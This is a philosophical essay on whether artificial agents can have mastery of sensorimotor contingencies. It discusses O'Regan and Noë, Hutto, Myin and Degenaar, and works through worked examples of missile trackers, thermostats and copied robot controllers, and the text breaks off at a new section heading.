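# Whether artificial agents can possess mastery of sensorimotor contingencies

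## Sensorimotor contingencies and O'Regan's claim about robots

According to the sensorimotor theory of perception, perceiving is something an organism does with its body, not a picture that forms in its brain. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave the theory its best-known form in 2001. On their account, to see or touch a thing is to explore it with a practical mastery of how one's movements change what one's senses receive. O'Regan later concluded that a robot with the right body and abilities would have sensations rather than merely process signals. Whether he is right depends on what this practical mastery consists of and whether it is enough for sensation.

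In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) explain their starting point with a story about an underwater vessel. Engineers are steering it by cable around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the connections. The engineers still get readings, but they no longer know which come from the sonar and which from a camera, or what each lever moves. They can work this out by moving the levers and watching how the readings change. O'Regan and Noë think the brain faces the same task, because nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as visual or auditory. On their account, seeing differs from hearing in how sensory input changes when one moves.

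A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between what an agent does and how its sensory input changes as a result. ("Contingency" here means dependence, not chance.) O'Regan and Noë call a perceiver's practical command of these laws "mastery". They hold that seeing requires the perceiver to be exercising this mastery at the time, so having learned the laws in the past is not enough.

### Laws of the eye and laws of the object

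O'Regan and Noë divide sensorimotor contingencies into two kinds. The first kind comes from the sensory apparatus. When an eye rotates, the image slides across the curved retina and distorts in a way that depends on the eyeball's shape. When a person walks forward, the image expands, and when she blinks, it goes blank. Hearing follows different laws. Blinking doesn't affect it, turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and walking towards a sound makes it louder without changing its pitch. On their view, these differences make seeing visual and hearing auditory.

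Other contingencies come from the objects. A round coin's outline becomes elliptical when the coin tilts, and a jug's handle disappears from view when the jug turns. People with ordinary sight barely notice this, but O'Regan and Noë cite a patient, born blind with cataracts and later given sight, who was surprised that a coin should change its shape so drastically. They propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moved. Exploring the same coin by hand involves different laws, since touch has no point of view and objects do not feel smaller from farther away.

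A camera makes the difference exact. Suppose it can turn on the spot about the centre of its lens, and can also slide sideways without turning. If it turns through a small angle θ, every point near the centre of the image shifts by about θ, whatever its distance. A turn of 0.05 radians (just under three degrees) moves a cup 2 metres away and a tree 10 metres away by the same 0.05 radians. If instead the camera slides sideways by a distance d, a point straight ahead at distance Z shifts by about d/Z radians. For a sideways step of 0.1 metres this gives:

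- the cup, at 2 metres: 0.1/2 = 0.05 radians
- the tree, at 10 metres: 0.1/10 = 0.01 radians

The cup shifts by 0.05 radians whether the camera slides or turns, so an observer has to watch the tree as well to tell which movement the camera made. An agent that knows how far it has slid, d, can estimate an object's distance, Z, by dividing d by the shift. A slide of 0.1 metres and a shift of 0.05 radians put the cup at about 2 metres. If the camera turns a little while it slides, the turn adds the same amount to both shifts, so the difference of 0.04 radians between cup and tree does not change.

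The law for turning belongs to the apparatus. It holds for this camera in front of any scene, so it provides no information about the scene. The law for sliding reveals how far away the object is, but it also partly concerns the apparatus, because the formula d/Z is as much a fact about lenses as about cups, and the cup contributes only the value of Z. O'Regan and Noë allow for this by treating the object-related contingencies as a subset of those that visual exploration makes possible, the subset that corresponds to size, shape, distance and the like.

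Later writers also distinguish contingencies by how long the action takes. In *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Pak (2023) adapts terms from Buhrmann and colleagues to distinguish "constraints", the immediate physical consequences of a movement, from "habits", regularities that appear only as an agent keeps acting on what it senses. Both camera laws are constraints. A fielder who catches a high ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady speed has a habit. In the simplest mathematical version that Pak describes, the agent's next sensory state is the product *As*, where the vector *s* is its current sensory state and the matrix *A* is its action. This version assumes that only the agent's own action changes its input. Pak acknowledges that this is a simplification, and it is a large one because objects such as cups can also move when the agent does nothing.

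### The hand on the bottle and the softness of a sponge

The term "sensorimotor contingency" goes back to Donald MacKay, a physicist turned brain researcher whose work O'Regan and Noë name as their main inspiration. MacKay asked readers to imagine a blind person holding a bottle. The hand touches the glass in only a few places, and if it stays still, the receptors in the skin soon adapt and send very little signal. Yet the person feels a whole bottle. MacKay explained this by proposing that the nervous system is ready for what would happen if the hand moved. The glass would slide smoothly under the fingers, the grip would narrow towards the neck, and further down the fingers would reach the rough edge of a paper label.

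He then suggested that the eye is like this hand. It samples the bottle a patch at a time, and the impression of seeing all of it depends on being ready for what the next glance would bring. *Precis of Action in perception* (Noë, 2006) extends the comparison to every sense and calls all perception "touch-like". If that is right, a perceiver doesn't need a complete inner copy of the bottle, because it can sample the bottle again. But it does need some grasp of movements it is not making, and it isn't obvious what kind of grasp that has to be.

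In O'Regan's later writing, the standard example of a felt quality is the softness of a sponge. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, argue that to feel softness is to know, in a practical way, that one is engaged with something that yields when one presses. They deny that softness detectors in the fingertips produce the feeling, or that some neural process has softness as its intrinsic quality. They claim that their account has an advantage over any account in terms of brain processes. Whatever neural process a scientist proposes for softness, one can always imagine it accompanying a feeling of hardness. It is much harder to imagine pressing something, finding that it gives way under every finger, and still feeling hardness.

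The sponge example is persuasive, but it is close to the easiest case for the theory, because squeezing is an action and "soft" nearly means what happens when one squeezes. O'Regan (2014), in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, admits that colours and smells, and perhaps sounds and passive touch, do not seem to involve acting on anything. He calls the claim that they will fit too the theory's "wager". For colour, O'Regan and colleagues have at least a candidate action in eye movements. Pigment and colour receptors are spread unevenly across the retina, so moving the eye over a red patch changes the input differently from moving it over a blue one. Even with the sponge, a doubter might accept that being soft consists in yielding to pressure and still ask why pressing the sponge should be accompanied by any sensation.

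### Feel and the explanatory gap

O'Regan uses "feel" to mean what it is like to have a sensory experience, such as seeing red or being in pain. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and they call the felt qualities qualia. Joseph Levine coined the term "explanatory gap" for the apparent impossibility of explaining, from even a complete description of nerve cells, why their activity feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all.

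The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A person is access-conscious of a red light if she can use the fact that it is red in her decisions, reasoning and speech. Access consciousness is defined by how information is used, so nobody sees any difficulty in principle in explaining it scientifically or building it. Phenomenal consciousness is what seems to be left over once access is explained. Block thinks one can occur without the other, but O'Regan holds that a person consciously feels a quality only if she has cognitive access to it, meaning that she can use it in these ways. Someone who washes up while deep in conversation handles the sponge well, but in O'Regan's view she is not consciously feeling its softness.

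O'Regan and Noë changed their emphasis in dealing with the explanatory gap. In the main text of their 2001 article, they write that qualia are "an illusion" and that there is no real gap to close. They say that experience has a qualitative character, but that this lies in what the perceiver does, so it is a mistake to look for an inner state that carries it. In their reply to critical commentaries in the same journal issue, they say that they are explaining why sensations have a feel, not dismissing it. They also divide the gap into separate questions: why a thing looks round and not square, why an experience is visual and not tactile, and why there is any experience at all. Differences between sensorimotor contingencies bear directly on the first two questions, but several commentators doubted that they help answer the third.

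### Enactivism and phenomenology

Much of the debate about the theory has been among people who, like its proponents, dislike explanations that appeal to inner pictures. Enactivists hold that the mind consists in active engagement with an environment, but they disagree about which kind of engagement matters.

In *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) call their position sensorimotor enactivism. They hold that perceptual consciousness is the exercise of perceptual capacities, together with the behaviour that expresses them, and that being alive matters only so far as it affects those capacities.

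Autopoietic enactivism treats life as essential to the mind. "Autopoiesis" means self-production, as when a cell keeps making its own parts. On this view, the mind is continuous with life and depends on autonomy and sense-making. An autonomous system is a network of processes that produces and sustains itself, and so has its own norms. Sense-making is the agent's evaluation of its situation as good or bad for its own continuation. A machine without autonomy and sense-making would not be a conscious perceiver, however well it tracked and handled things.

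Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that basic perception involves no representational content, only capacities shaped by past interaction. They object to O'Regan's appeal to cognitive access, which they regard as a concession to the picture of the mind his theory was meant to replace. They would keep the sensorimotor part of the theory and drop cognitive access.

Phenomenology is an older tradition, founded by Edmund Husserl and continued by Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Its method is to describe experience carefully from the subject's point of view. Its central concept for this topic is the lived body, which is the body as the subject experiences it and acts from it, rather than as an object that could be weighed or photographed. Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity*, welcomes O'Regan and Noë's work and then poses what he calls the "body-body problem" of how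 the lived body relates to the living organism that one also is.

### The claim about robots

O'Regan and Noë first made the claim in their 2001 reply to critics. Suppose a robot has knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies and can use the fact that it is exercising this knowledge in its planning and acting. Suppose also that, because of its body and surroundings, its input changes when it moves and sudden changes seize its attention. O'Regan and Noë write that it would then be correct to say that there is something it is like for this robot to perceive, "and the robot would agree!" When two critics offered a machine that plays ping-pong, O'Regan and Noë answered that it was far too simple to qualify.

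O'Regan has maintained the claim since, mostly writing alone. *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* (2007) described raw feel in a robot as "a theoretical possibility" that was still a long way off. A 2010 talk, *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, added the requirement of a self: robots with enough cognitive capacity to have a self and to access their own interactions should be able to have phenomenal consciousness. His 2011 book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, set out the full argument. In *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels* (2012), which drew on the book, O'Regan reversed the usual order of difficulty. He argued that the sensorimotor approach had overcome the "hard" problem of feel, while access consciousness and the self remained to be built, both very difficult but not logically impossible. The 2014 chapter is more guarded about what access requires. O'Regan says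 there that a dishwashing robot that picked out sponges by their softness would not thereby be conscious of the softness, and would have to show that it knew what it was doing in a wider context.

O'Regan's claim combines two separate questions, whether a machine can have mastery of sensorimotor contingencies and whether mastery would bring feel. He and Noë credit a missile guidance system with a kind of mastery, but O'Regan is sure that it feels nothing, so he answers the two questions differently in at least one case. An autopoietic enactivist might grant a robot any amount of perceptual ability and still deny that it feels. Someone else might accept that real mastery brings feel but doubt that any machine has had it.

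Whether machines can have mastery of sensorimotor contingencies is hard to answer as it stands, because O'Regan and Noë explain "mastery" in several ways within a few pages, and a thermostat might satisfy one of them and none of the others. They say that the animal or its brain must be "tuned to" the laws of sensorimotor contingency. They also say that the perceiver has practical knowledge of these laws, which need not be put into words and which extends to what would happen under movements not yet made. Elsewhere they say that visual experience rests on know-how and "the possession of skills". They add that talk of mastery makes sense only relative to the system's purpose in its usual setting, but they don't say whether the purpose has to be the system's own.

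## Mastery as attunement: the missile that tracks its target

In O'Regan and Noë's least demanding sense of mastery, a system has mastery of sensorimotor contingencies if it is "tuned to" them. Their example is a missile that chases an enemy plane while zigzagging to avoid gunfire. When the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts to the right in its sights, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. To stay on the plane's tail, the guidance system has to respond to these changes in the right way. If it does, O'Regan and Noë are willing to say, in quotation marks, that it "has mastery over" the relations between its movements and its input. Mastery as attunement requires only that the system's behaviour fit the contingencies, whether or not the system knows or predicts anything.

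O'Regan and Noë then imagine that the missile is out of order. The camera still works and the picture still reaches the guidance system, but the system doesn't make proper use of it, and they say it has lost its mastery. Next they imagine the same system at a fun fair, where riders want scary lunges and violent braking that would ruin a chase. Mastery there might involve a different set of laws. They therefore tie mastery to a system's purpose and habitual setting.

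### A tracker with one setting

A stripped-down tracker makes the idea exact. Suppose the plane hangs still, 80 pixels to the right of centre in the missile's sights. For each degree that the missile turns right, the image moves g pixels to the left. The value of g depends on the lens, and here it is 10. The guidance system follows one rule, which is to turn right by k degrees for every pixel of error. If the error before a turn is e, the error after it is:

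e − gke = (1 − gk)e

With k at 0.05, gk is 0.5 and each turn halves the error, from 80 pixels to 40, 20 and 10. The error shrinks whenever gk lies between 0 and 2, so any k in that range is tuned to the job. Other values of k give the missile's other careers:

- At k = 0, the picture arrives and nothing happens. The error stays at 80, as in the missile that registers its input without using it.
- At k = −0.05, the missile turns the wrong way and the error grows from 80 to 120 and 180.
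- At k = 0.2, it overshoots by as much as it was off, and swings between 80 and −80 for ever. This is useless against planes and about right for a fun fair.

The system contains only a number, k, that happens to suit the lens. It has no record that turning left moves the image right. The value of k alone doesn't make the system attuned, either. If a mechanic fits a lens with a g of 50, the old k of 0.05 gives successive errors of 80, −120 and 180, and the missile loses the plane even though its guidance system hasn't changed.

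O'Regan and Noë rely on this difference between a law and a system's adjustment to it when they answer Ned Block, who thought their view implied that any two systems with the same input-output relations have the same experience. They reply with two people in reversing goggles, one who has adapted to them and one who has just put them on. Both face the same contingencies but differ in their mastery of them. The same head movement changes the input in the same way for both (in the tracker's terms, g is −10 for each), but the newcomer still has the old k and turns the wrong way.

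### What "exercised now" requires

O'Regan and Noë require mastery to be exercised now because a person who has learned to recognise thousands of things by sight doesn't see them all at once. Similarly, the missile may store programs for following different kinds of plane, each with its own speed and way of turning. It has mastery of them all but uses only the program for the plane in front of it. The contingencies a person is using at a given moment determine which object she sees.

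O'Regan and Noë count the missile as tracking the plane "now" even when the plane has slipped out of its field of view, because the missile "knows" that a suitable change of course would bring the plane back. They make the same point about the eye, which gets only a smear while it jumps from one place to another, although seeing does not stop. The one-setting tracker cannot recover the plane in this way, because without an image it has no error to correct and so does not turn. It would need at least some trace of which way the plane went, so O'Regan and Noë already require more than a well-chosen k.

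Exercising mastery does not require moving, either. They say that a paralysed person can see, provided that she once had some control over her visual input. They add this proviso in passing, but it matters a good deal for machines.

### Thermostats, immune systems and the broken missile

A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 satisfies the criterion. Its switching changes the temperature it senses and fits the way a heated room warms up. It also has a purpose and a habitual setting, though if someone mounts it right above the radiator, it will shut off the heating while the room is still cold. An electrician who wires it backwards makes it the equivalent of the missile at k = −0.05. Even if switching on a boiler doesn't count as the bodily movement O'Regan and Noë usually speak of, a thermostat on wheels that rolled towards the fire when cold and away from it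 when hot would satisfy the criterion.

An immune system qualifies too, if its responses count as actions. Its cells release antibodies, the antibodies clear away the molecules that provoked them, and the response dies down. An immune system that attacks the body's own joints is badly tuned by the same standard applied to the missile.

The criterion does exclude a security camera that only records, which has a k of 0, and a computer whose output never affects its input, which in effect has a g of 0. O'Regan and Noë give roughly the second reason in response to another of Block's cases. Block argued that the contingencies available to a paralysed and nearly blind person would be simple enough to program into a laptop, which plainly would not see. They answer that a machine without a body cannot have practical familiarity with how input varies with bodily movement. The laptop would contain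 a description of the contingencies but could not master them.

Even the exclusion of the security camera is doubtful, because O'Regan and Noë grant that the broken missile has "a kind of ineffectual mastery". If a system that makes no proper use of its input can have even ineffectual mastery, it is hard to say what would have none, other than a system that lacks senses or a body.

O'Regan seems to require little for mastery. Degenaar and O'Regan credit the missile with a "sensing capacity", an objective property that shows in how it responds when the target moves. On their account, a perceiver has capacities of the same sort but can use them in many situations and express them in many kinds of behaviour, and consciousness also requires cognitive access. If mastery means attunement, then simple machines have had it for decades, so attunement cannot be what distinguishes someone who sees from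 a thermostat.

### Hutto's objection to "knowledge"

The missile tracks its target without knowledge, yet O'Regan and Noë repeatedly describe mastery as knowledge. They call this knowledge practical, but they also write that "our brains have extracted such laws", and that the brain registers when the laws fail to hold. The laws fail, for example, when someone with new glasses sees the scene distort as she moves her head, or when blinking makes no difference in a dream.

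Daniel Hutto thinks this way of talking brings back the view of the mind that the theory was supposed to replace. *Knowing what?* (Hutto 2005) starts from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. Enactivists say that perceiving is a matter of knowing how, but Hutto points out that O'Regan and Noë write that the brain must judge whether an object is stationary, or that in certain conditions it would have to assume that the observer was dreaming. To judge or assume is to judge or assume that something is the case, so a brain that did these things would be using knowledge of facts, or inner representations that served the same purpose. O'Regan and Noë had granted part of this in 2001, when they told critics that knowledge of the laws "must surely be represented". They rejected the idea that seeing consists in having an inner representation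 of the scene.

Hutto sees no need for even that much. A rock near the Earth's surface falls with an acceleration of 32 feet per second per second, but nobody supposes that the rock has mastered the law describing its fall. The laws of sensorimotor contingency may likewise be scientists' descriptions of what eyes and brains do. Hutto allows that brain processes keep pace with changes outside and that one could call this attunement, but it doesn't follow that the brain consults a rule. An engineer watching the tracker could write down (1 − gk)e and find it useful, but the formula would play no part in the steering.

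He also asks why anyone should call the broken missile's mastery ineffectual. It still responds regularly to its input, so one could equally credit it with a sound mastery of different contingencies. A missile with k at −0.05, for example, is very good at getting planes out of its sights. To tell which of the two systems is faulty, one has to know what they are supposed to do, and a description of their behaviour does not show this. With an artefact this is easy, because somebody built it for a purpose. For natural systems, Hutto appeals to proper functions, meaning the effects through which organs of that type proved useful in the past. Lungs can fail at their proper function, but nobody attributes that failure to a lack of knowledge.

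Hutto makes his most telling point by rewriting one of O'Regan and Noë's sentences. They say that the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in knowing that its image would shift one way on the retina if the eye moved left, and the other way if it moved right. Hutto first replaces "knowing that" with "knowing how". The sentence then implies that ordinary perceivers know how to move their eyes so as to shift images on their retinas, which is not remotely plausible. So he removes knowledge altogether, and seeing a stationary object now consists in the fact that the image would shift in these ways. He considers this version uncontroversial, and thinks it implies only that perceiving is an activity that requires certain abilities.

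The last version gives up too much. The image also shifts lawfully for someone new to reversing goggles and for the missile at k = 0, and the facts Hutto lists are the same whether or not anyone has adapted to them. By removing mastery, he also removes the perceiver's side of the relation, and he has to rely on the "abilities" he mentions at the end to supply it.

Another of Hutto's arguments is weaker still. He points out that people whose expectations fail go on seeing, so seeing cannot simply consist in having the right expectations. O'Regan and Noë could reply that seeing gets worse by degrees as mastery does, but Hutto thinks they would then be giving up any special connection between the two. Yet this gradual decline is what one would expect if vision did depend on mastery.

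### Attunement with a history

Hutto's fellow radical enactivist Erik Myin tried to account for the perceiver's side without appealing to knowledge. In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar accept Hutto's complaint that knowledge which "mediates" perception amounts to an intermediate representation, even if one calls it implicit. They keep the word "attunement" and define it by its origin. An organism is attuned if a history of interactions has left it sensitive, in perception and action, to how stimuli change with movement.

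Myin and Degenaar distinguish an external aspect of attunement, the conditions to which the organism has become attuned, from an internal aspect, the changes in the organism that make this possible. Here g is the external aspect and k the internal one. They insist that the internal aspect need not represent the external one, just as a bird's wing suits the air without representing it. Loughlin, in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*, takes a related argument from Hutto and Myin. A tree's rings vary reliably with its age, so a forester can use them to work out its age, but that does not give the rings content that could be true or false. One could reply that k represents the lens, since an engineer who knew that the tracker worked could make a rough guess at g from k. Myin and Degenaar can agree about the engineer but deny that the tracker itself uses k in that way.

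In people, the history clearly matters. Myin and Degenaar review studies of inverting glasses, whose wearers at first see the scene swing about whenever they move their heads. In several of these studies, wearers learned within six to ten days to see where things were, though other researchers have not found this. Wearers adapted very little when a chin rest kept their heads still. Adaptation can also be partial, so that a wearer sees passing cars in their correct positions but still reads their licence plates as if in a mirror. The instability suggests that experience depends on how input changes with movement and not on the input alone, since turning an image upside down would not by itself make it unstable. Wearers also seem to have to move to become attuned again. But none of this is evidence against attunement arising in some other way in a different kind of system.

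Myin and Degenaar write their definition for organisms, but if it extends to machines at all, some kinds of training fit it easily. Suppose a tracker starts with k at 0, tries small changes, and keeps those that reduce its error. Its actions change its input, and the results change how it acts next time. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë welcomed a commentator's example of a neural network that had learned by trial and reward to follow objects without representing them, and called it a concrete instance of their idea. They also imagined a network attached to an eye-like sensor and a muscle-like device for moving it, and expected it to learn the laws of its own apparatus first, because those hold whatever objects are in view. A tracker that engineers had fitted to recordings of another missile's flights would be a more doubtful case, because only the other missile would have had the interactions.

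It is less clear whether simulated evolution can produce attunement. A programmer fills a simulation with trackers that have random settings, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. A tracker in the last generation has a good k before it has done anything, because its predecessors' interactions shaped the number. If only an individual's own past counts, this tracker is not attuned, but neither is an animal that can follow a moving object from birth. Radical enactivists have reason to let ancestors count, since the bird's wing owes its fit to ancestors, and so do the proper functions by which Hutto tells a working organ from a failing one. If ancestors do count, excluding simulated ones would take a further argument.

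### A copied controller

Suppose engineers train a robot to follow a rolling ball with its camera, then copy its controller into an identically built robot that has never been switched on. The second robot immediately follows the ball just as well. By the standard O'Regan and Noë apply to the missile, it has mastery, because its behaviour fits the contingencies. Taken literally, Myin and Degenaar's definition implies that it lacks mastery, because it has acquired nothing through interactions.

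Someone who holds to the literal definition can point only to the past to say what the first robot has that the second lacks. Myin and Degenaar say that the changes produced by an organism's history keep their causal powers without having to represent that history. But the second robot contains all the same changes. Giving the second robot time to build up a history wouldn't help much, either. If it learns only from its errors and makes none, it could follow balls for a year without its controller changing, and it would be odd if that year had made it attuned.

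A defender could say that the copy inherits the original's history, much as a young bird inherits its ancestors'. But suppose the engineer of a third robot never trained anything and instead calculated its settings from the lens specification. If these settings exactly match the copied ones, the second and third robots are physically alike, and calling only one of them attuned would make attunement depend on where the settings came from.

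Jan Degenaar, who co-wrote *Enactive Vision*, also wrote the article with O'Regan, which gives history a smaller role. Degenaar and O'Regan use history to explain which contingencies an agent becomes attuned to. People normally move both eyes together, so they get little practice at the independent eye movements of a chameleon. But Degenaar and O'Regan deny that having an experience depends on having had a past. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's "swampman", a creature that comes into existence by accident, and argue that if we had come into existence this way a minute ago, our experiences would be no less vivid or real. They say the same holds for robots, whose bodily capacities can be explained in the same terms whether someone designed them or they developed over time. By that reasoning, all three robots are attuned.

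This is hard to reconcile with O'Regan and Noë's claim that a paralysed person can see if she once controlled her visual input. If the engineers lock the second robot's motors before switching it on for the first time, it fails that condition. Yet its controller is in the same state as the original robot's would be if the original's motors were locked, and Degenaar and O'Regan's later argument implies that the missing past should make no difference.

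An account of mastery that ignores history still has to distinguish a working system from a broken one. On Hutto's account, proper functions depend on ancestors. Swampman has no ancestors, so his organs have no proper functions and cannot malfunction. We can judge the copied robot, like the missile, by its engineers' purposes, but then the standard comes from the engineers rather than the robot.

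The copy also supports the view that only the controller matters. The philosopher Andy Clark raised this possibility about devices that let blind people perceive distant objects through a camera connected to vibrators on the skin. Users learn to perceive this way only if they move the camera themselves. Clark suggests that the movement may be needed only for "training and tuning" circuits in the brain, which can then produce the experience without further help. Block makes the general point that activity may cause an experience without being part of the experience.

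Loughlin thinks that the appeal to know-how leaves the theory exposed to Block's objection. If a person must be moving now to see, paralysis refutes the theory. If it is enough that she moved in the past and kept the know-how, her movements may have only caused her experience, without being part of it. Loughlin therefore follows Hutto in dropping know-how. He holds that facts about a perceiver's body and its engagement with things both produce experience and constitute it. On this view, the copied robot would qualify as readily as the original, as long as "produce" refers to what the robot is doing now. If it also covered the training, the two robots would differ, but only in how their state was produced.

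The view that only the controller matters is wrong as a claim about attunement. If the engineers load the copied settings into a robot with a lens five times as strong, it may lose the ball. In a computer with no camera, the settings are not tuned to anything. But Clark and Block are talking about experience, and dreams support their view. O'Regan and Noë accept that brain activity during a dream is enough to produce the dream. Myin and Degenaar call such experience "derivative", because it owes its character almost entirely to past interactions. That is plausible for human sleepers. But a swampman who fell asleep in his first minute would have no past interactions, and if his waking experience is as real as anyone's, it is hard to see why he shouldn't dream. Myin and Degenaar would have to deny him dreams, or accept that the past matters only through the state it leaves behind, which an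 engineer can copy in a robot.

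## Mastery as knowledge of what would happen

Attunement shows in how well a system's movements fit its input, so it explains little about a perceiver who keeps still, such as MacKay's blind person, whose hand rests on a bottle without tracking anything. O'Regan and Noë report MacKay's view that a person can see a whole bottle because she has knowledge of "a certain web of contingencies", which covers the neck and the label even while she looks at neither. On this reading, a perceiver with mastery has counterfactual knowledge of how her input would change if she moved differently.

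Gilbert Ryle made a similar point in 1949 about a man looking at a thimble. The man knows how thimbles look, so he is "ready to anticipate, though he need not actually anticipate", how this one will look from nearer or farther away. If he walks up to it, it looks as he was prepared for it to look. Ryle says the man has "expectation-propensities", which are easiest to notice when something violates them. He would be startled, for example, if the thimble shrank as he approached.

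The tracker with one setting cannot detect an unexpected result. If it turns and the image stays where it was, the error is the same as before, so it turns again by the same amount, and would keep doing so indefinitely. A thermostat can detect an unexpected result if it has an alarm that rings when an hour of heating hasn't warmed the room. The alarm embodies one expectation about the effect of the thermostat's own action. Since even a device this simple can have an expectation, the more important question is which kind mastery requires, and how many.

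### Forecasts, action-conditioned predictions and hindsight

Let h stand for everything an agent has sensed and done so far, and o for its next input. Three different probabilities are easy to confuse:

- A forecast, P(o | h), is the probability of the next input given the past.
- An action-conditioned prediction, P(o | h, do(a)), is the probability of the next input if the agent chooses action a.
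- A hindsight judgement, P(O(b) = x | h, O(a) = y), is the probability that action b would have produced input x, when the agent in fact took action a and received y.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It indicates that the agent sets the action itself rather than observing that the action occurred. Suppose a human operator controls a robot's gripper in a room with equal numbers of sponges and bricks painted to look like sponges. She handled them all beforehand and presses only the sponges. In recordings of her work, every object she presses yields, so a system that learned from them would put the probability of yielding, given a press, at 1. When the robot starts choosing what to press, the probability is actually 1/2. Knowing the contingencies requires knowing the second probability, and some robots built on the sensorimotor theory store probabilities of roughly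 this form.

Knowing what a different action would have shown takes more than predicting what each action will show. Imagine two potteries. In one, every jug has a single handle, on the left or the right equally often. In the other, half the jugs have two handles and half have none. A post hides the middle of each jug, so an agent has to lean left to see a handle on the left, and right to see one on the right. An attendant changes the jug after every look. In both potteries, leaning either way shows a handle half the time, so the action-conditioned predictions are identical. But if the agent has just leaned left and seen no handle, leaning right would certainly have shown one in the first pottery and certainly not in the second. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not, in general, settle what another action would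 have led to on the same occasion. That also requires knowing the chance factors at work and how they link the results of different actions.

Pearl reserves the word "counterfactual" for hindsight, whereas writers on perception use it for any movement one isn't making. Hindsight matters less for perception than for regret, because ordinary objects such as jugs stay where they are. An agent that leaned left can lean right a moment later, and it should then expect to see what an action-conditioned prediction gives, taking account of what it has just seen. MacKay's example of the hand and Ryle's example of the man also involve readiness for movements that are still possible.

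### Two trackers that behave alike

Two cameras are following a football that lies 8 degrees to the right of centre. One, the bare tracker, stores no predictions. It turns by half the error it measures each time, so its errors are 8, 4, 2 and 1 degrees. The other, the modelling tracker, has a stored map of the room and a formula for how the image changes when it moves. Before each turn, it calculates the error that various turns would leave and picks the one that would halve the current error, so its errors are also 8, 4, 2 and 1 degrees.

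Nobody watching the two cameras could tell them apart. But the map puts the football 2 metres away, in front of a wall 8 metres away, with a light switch on the wall 3 degrees inside the ball's right-hand edge and so out of sight. With the ball now almost straight ahead, an engineer could ask the modelling tracker for the result of a step 0.2 metres to the right. A point at distance Z shifts left by 0.2/Z radians, which gives:

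- the football: 0.2/2 = 0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees
- the wall: 0.2/8 = 0.025 radians, or about 1.4 degrees

The ball would slide 4.3 degrees to the left against the wall, and the switch would come into view. No one could work this out from what the bare tracker contains. The two cameras would behave differently only if someone changed their task, for instance to finding the light switch.

The modelling tracker's answer draws on a law (0.2/Z) and on facts about this particular room. O'Regan and Noë accept knowledge of laws, but they deny that the brain contains any "re"-presentation of the world, since the world is there to consult and serves as its own external representation. Yet someone who knew just the law could expect a sideways step to uncover some strip of wall, but nothing more specific. To expect a light switch there, or a paper label lower down the bottle, she must have kept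 some information about this wall or this bottle. MacKay's example therefore already needs a little memory of the scene, though a note as sparse as "label, further down" would be enough.

### Counterfactual richness and bodily constraints

In 2014 the neuroscientist Anil Seth built this kind of readiness into predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to correct itself. He proposed that the brain's models also encode how input would change under many possible actions. He called a model that encodes many such changes "counterfactually rich", and he used this richness to explain why the things we see seem really present. One of his test cases was synaesthesia, in which some people see a colour whenever they look at a certain letter. The colour usually doesn't seem to them to be part of the world, as the ink does. On Seth's account,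 the brain's model of such a colour encodes little about how it would change as the person moved, so the colour lacks presence.

It isn't obvious how to measure a model's richness, but counting the kinds of movement and the kinds of thing it covers is more sensible than counting its predictions. The formula 0.2/Z is one case of d/Z, which gives a shift for every possible step size d, so a model with that single formula makes infinitely many predictions. O'Regan and Noë noticed the same thing about shape. They write that the distortions a shape could undergo form an infinite set, and that the brain copes by abstracting laws from it. If one counts predictions, the modelling tracker is as rich as anything could be. If one counts kinds of movement and thing, it is quite poor, since it makes no predictions about squeezing the football or kicking it.

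Martin Flament-Fultot replied to Seth in 2016 that mastery doesn't depend on stored counterfactuals. In his view, constraints implement it. The way a body's parts are connected and the way it interacts with its surroundings already rule out most of the wrong movements, so the brain doesn't need to store what each one would lead to.

*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) first lets the motor command m take any value, independent of the agent's inner state. The sensory state is then a function of the motor command, s = g(m), and the partial derivative ∂s/∂m gives the change in sensory input for a small change in movement. The paper calls this whole relation the "sensorimotor environment". It covers every movement the agent could make, and it is the same for all agents with the same body in the same surroundings, whatever happens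 inside them. When m is made to depend on the agent's inner state again, the agent follows only some of the possible paths, which make up its "sensorimotor habitat".

The sensorimotor environment consists of facts about what would happen, which are true whether or not an agent stores them. The bare tracker inhabits the same sensorimotor environment as the modelling tracker, including the light switch. Flament-Fultot in effect claims that an agent can live well in such an environment without storing a copy of it.

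Several known cases fit this claim. Buhrmann and colleagues describe experiments by Lenay and others in which people judged how far away a lamp was, using a single light sensor fixed to one hand. The sensor registered only light or no light, which it signalled by vibration. People succeeded only if they swung the arm in an arc that kept the sensor pointing at the lamp, which required bending the elbow and shoulder in a fixed relation to each other. Baseball outfielders can also reach a fly ball without predicting where or when it will land. Pak adds an experiment in which Mandyam Srinivasan flew bees down a corridor with vertical markers on its walls. Changing the spacing of the markers on one side made the bees fly nearer to that side or farther from it. They were steering by the way edges move in the visual field, which requires no map of the corridor.

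These cases make it hard to claim that skilled perception always depends on predictions about movements the perceiver hasn't made. In all of them, though, the perceiver is moving. An outfielder who stands still still sees the ball as having a far side, and a running strategy doesn't explain that. A defender of constraints could say that the body stays ready for what comes next, as a hand around a bottle is already shaped to follow the neck. Roger Sperry's phrase "implicit preparation to respond", which O'Regan and Noë cite among the forerunners of their theory, fits this idea. But such readiness doesn't explain how a person can work out that turning the bottle would bring the label into view, and turn it for that reason, when she has never had that purpose before.

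### When capable agents must contain a model

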